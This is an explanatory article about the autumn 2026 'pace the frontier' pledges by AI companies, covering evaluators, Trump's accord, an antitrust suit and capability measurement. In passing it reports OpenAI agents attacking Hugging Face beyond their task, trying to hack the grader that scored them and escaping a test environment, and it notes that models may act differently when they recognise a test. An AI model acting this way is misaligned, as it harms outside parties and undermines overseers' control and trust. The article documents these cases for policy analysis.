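Anthropic had raised the idea before. Scientific American reported its plan to spend months working out with governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Employees of leading AI companies had also signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier". Then, in early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a dire warning about AI's threat to humanity. Members of Congress pleaded with the Speaker to keep the House in session and act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced AI.

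*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the four statements on 12 September. The last column lists what each leader had promised by 16 September, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

| Time (Eastern) | Leader | Statement | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A 3,800-word essay arguing for a slower pace | To let outside evaluators work inside the company |
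| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX, which owns xAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | To do the same as Anthropic |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but "the details need working through" | None |

The two promises were about inspection, and what the leaders said about slowing down was still only a wish. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. That commitment probably cost OpenAI more than anything else the leaders said that day.

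### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an alarming incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the "grader" that judged their performance. He worried that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

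Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens. He believed that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

- Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives outsiders the access of an employee, including an office, a badge and a laptop. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
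- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei conceded that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- Global coordination: the United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's.

Amodei ranked the possible global agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a common standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

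Pacing, as he defined it, lets companies keep training new models, but they have to take enough time to make each one safe, and evaluators have to confirm that they did. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, described a pause as stepping on the brakes, and pacing as declining to bolt a rocket engine to the car. The aim is clear, but it would be hard to apply as a rule without a numerical limit. Another commenter in the same discussion supported pacing but admitted to not knowing how anyone would measure the speed limit.

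### How much time a lead can buy

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt. He and others in Silicon Valley also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agreed, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any more.

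A little arithmetic shows how tight this limit is. Suppose American companies are L months ahead and cut their speed to a fraction f of what it was, while their pursuers continue at full speed. The lead then lasts

L / (1 − f) months.

In that time the Americans make f × L / (1 − f) months of progress, which is L months less than they would have made at full speed. So they gain L months of delay however much they slow down. With a six-month lead, they gain six months by going at half speed for a year or by stopping completely for six months.

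The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on hacking tasks. If the overall lead is close to that, American companies acting alone cannot get the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. This may be too pessimistic, since pursuers learn a good deal from the leaders' published methods and products and would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did. Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips.

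Companies outside the pledges kept releasing models. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported, and Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December. Neither model was at the frontier, so the two companies put less pressure on the pledges than Chinese developers do.

### Trump's hoax and the White House accord

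Two days after the pledges, Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Fifteen days later he hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his new name for AI. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

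The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The same day, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more independent. According to Basu, the New York Times reported during the presentation that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns well before the company's models broke into other organisations' computers.

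In October Trump set up a task force on AI. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He had softened his view of the danger but still opposed binding rules, which Amodei's second step depends on.

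### Who gains from a slowdown

Slowing development is expensive for companies that are asking investors to fund growth. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, but also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI, which had postponed its own share sale, was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

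A slowdown doesn't hurt every company equally, however. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. A company in front has less to lose from a slowdown, because its rivals get fewer chances to overtake it. Amodei's essay does little to dispel the suspicion of self-interest, since he presents coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Anthropic's lead also counts in the proposal's favor, because the leader would never have supported a slowdown that hurt it badly, and a proposal from a company in last place would have looked like an attempt to catch up.

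### When rivals may agree to hold back

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the four companies made a deal on 12 September and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to the companies asking the government for rules (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). That is a sensible concession, because American courts protect the right of competitors to lobby together.

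The law in question is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down by itself for any reason, and several may do so at once if each decides independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that parallel behaviour alone does not support a lawsuit, so the subscribers have to show an agreement. Musk's "Dario is right" looks more like an opinion than a deal. Altman's statement that "we need to pace the frontier", with his promise to match Anthropic on evaluators, is better evidence for them, though the promise concerned safety checks and not speed.

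If the subscribers can prove an agreement, a judge has to decide how to assess it. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or cut output, whatever the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to improve products more slowly resembles a cut in output, but it is unusual enough that a judge would probably apply the rule of reason.

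Even then, safety is a weaker defence than it sounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had barred one another from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law assumes that competition is good, and only Congress can decide otherwise. AI companies that say a race is dangerous are making much the same argument. They could more easily defend narrower agreements, such as common tests or shared incident reports, which can help customers trust the products and leave every company free to move as fast as it likes. Of the parts of Amodei's plan, a shared speed limit is the hardest to defend this way.

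The pledges look uncomfortably similar to a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The car makers settled without a trial. Unlike the car makers, the AI companies say their delay protects the public, but under the engineers' case that difference in motive might not help them much.

Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Congress can grant a waiver by law. The Justice Department can also tell companies in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but that would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. Trump's accord does not protect the companies when they meet, because the Supreme Court held in *United States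 v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' tacit approval gives no immunity. Neither Congress nor the Justice Department seems to have granted a waiver by early December.

The court does not seem to have ruled on any part of the suit by then either. To win damages, the subscribers would have to show that the slowdown harmed them, and all four companies can cite what they have released or announced since. That would be their best evidence in court, but it would also suggest that they hadn't slowed down.

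### What the companies did next

One company, OpenAI, did pause training, but because of an accident. Fortune reported on 26 September that the company was pausing for the second time, after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

Anthropic kept its main promise in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the METR team had six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk from its models' misalignment was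 low. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Companies kept releasing new models. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 led the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on an index of real freelance projects. The company's previous best entry, Claude Opus 5.5, had scored about 21%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on Artificial Analysis's index the same month. Two months after saying Amodei was right, Musk predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, International Business Times UK reported.

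The pledges set no date, score or rate that these releases could violate, so none of this counts as defection. A company could also claim that it would have gone even faster without the pledge, and outsiders cannot check that claim.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily and hoped to formalise these steps later. He also opposed a federal law that would stop states from going further, and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz agreed on both points but thought Anthropic's idea of good practice was still "woefully inadequate" and that the company also speeds up the race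 by racing to set an example.

### Measuring the speed

On 20 November METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that the length of task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, against about one hour in March 2025. That is a doubling every four months or so, which gives no hint of a slowdown. But companies had probably planned or trained most of these models before 12 September, so the figures could not yet show the effect of the pledges.

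On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent progress had come more from better algorithms than from bigger training runs. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated.

Kaplan's finding makes it harder to limit the pace of AI by measuring computation. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so some of the strongest Claude models might not meet that part of its definition. The finding also weakens the best-developed technical proposal for verification. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips could occasionally record the state of the model they were training, so that inspectors could later check a sample of chips against the developer's account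 of the run. This could catch a secret giant training run, but it would do much less against a company that got the same improvement from a better idea. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, however.

The alternative is to limit abilities directly, as Amodei's self-improvement limit would. That requires measuring how much a company's AI speeds up the company's own research. METR attempted this in its first weeks inside Anthropic and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the evidence was also open to several interpretations,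 and researchers on both sides remained very uncertain.

Anthropic's reason is hard to dismiss, since describing how it speeds up its research would help others speed up theirs. But a rival deciding whether to keep its side of a bargain would want that evidence. Rivals can see almost nothing of self-improvement, which takes place inside the company, whereas a release is public on the day it happens.

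### Whether evaluators can do the checking

The best argument for embedded evaluators is that they can see what happens inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late, because a company may use the model internally long before then. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but its argument is sound. Outsiders who had tested only OpenAI's finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

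In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that it is not. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them.

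METR's critical review in October is some evidence of its independence, and Anthropic's own criteria bar evaluators from holding its shares or depending on it financially. The objection about authority still stands, because METR could publish a finding that Anthropic was improving its models too fast but could not make Anthropic slow down. Amodei's November proposal would give evaluators a legal basis. That would answer much of Gyges's complaint if Congress passed the proposal and evaluators could give a regulator the evidence that companies will not show one another.
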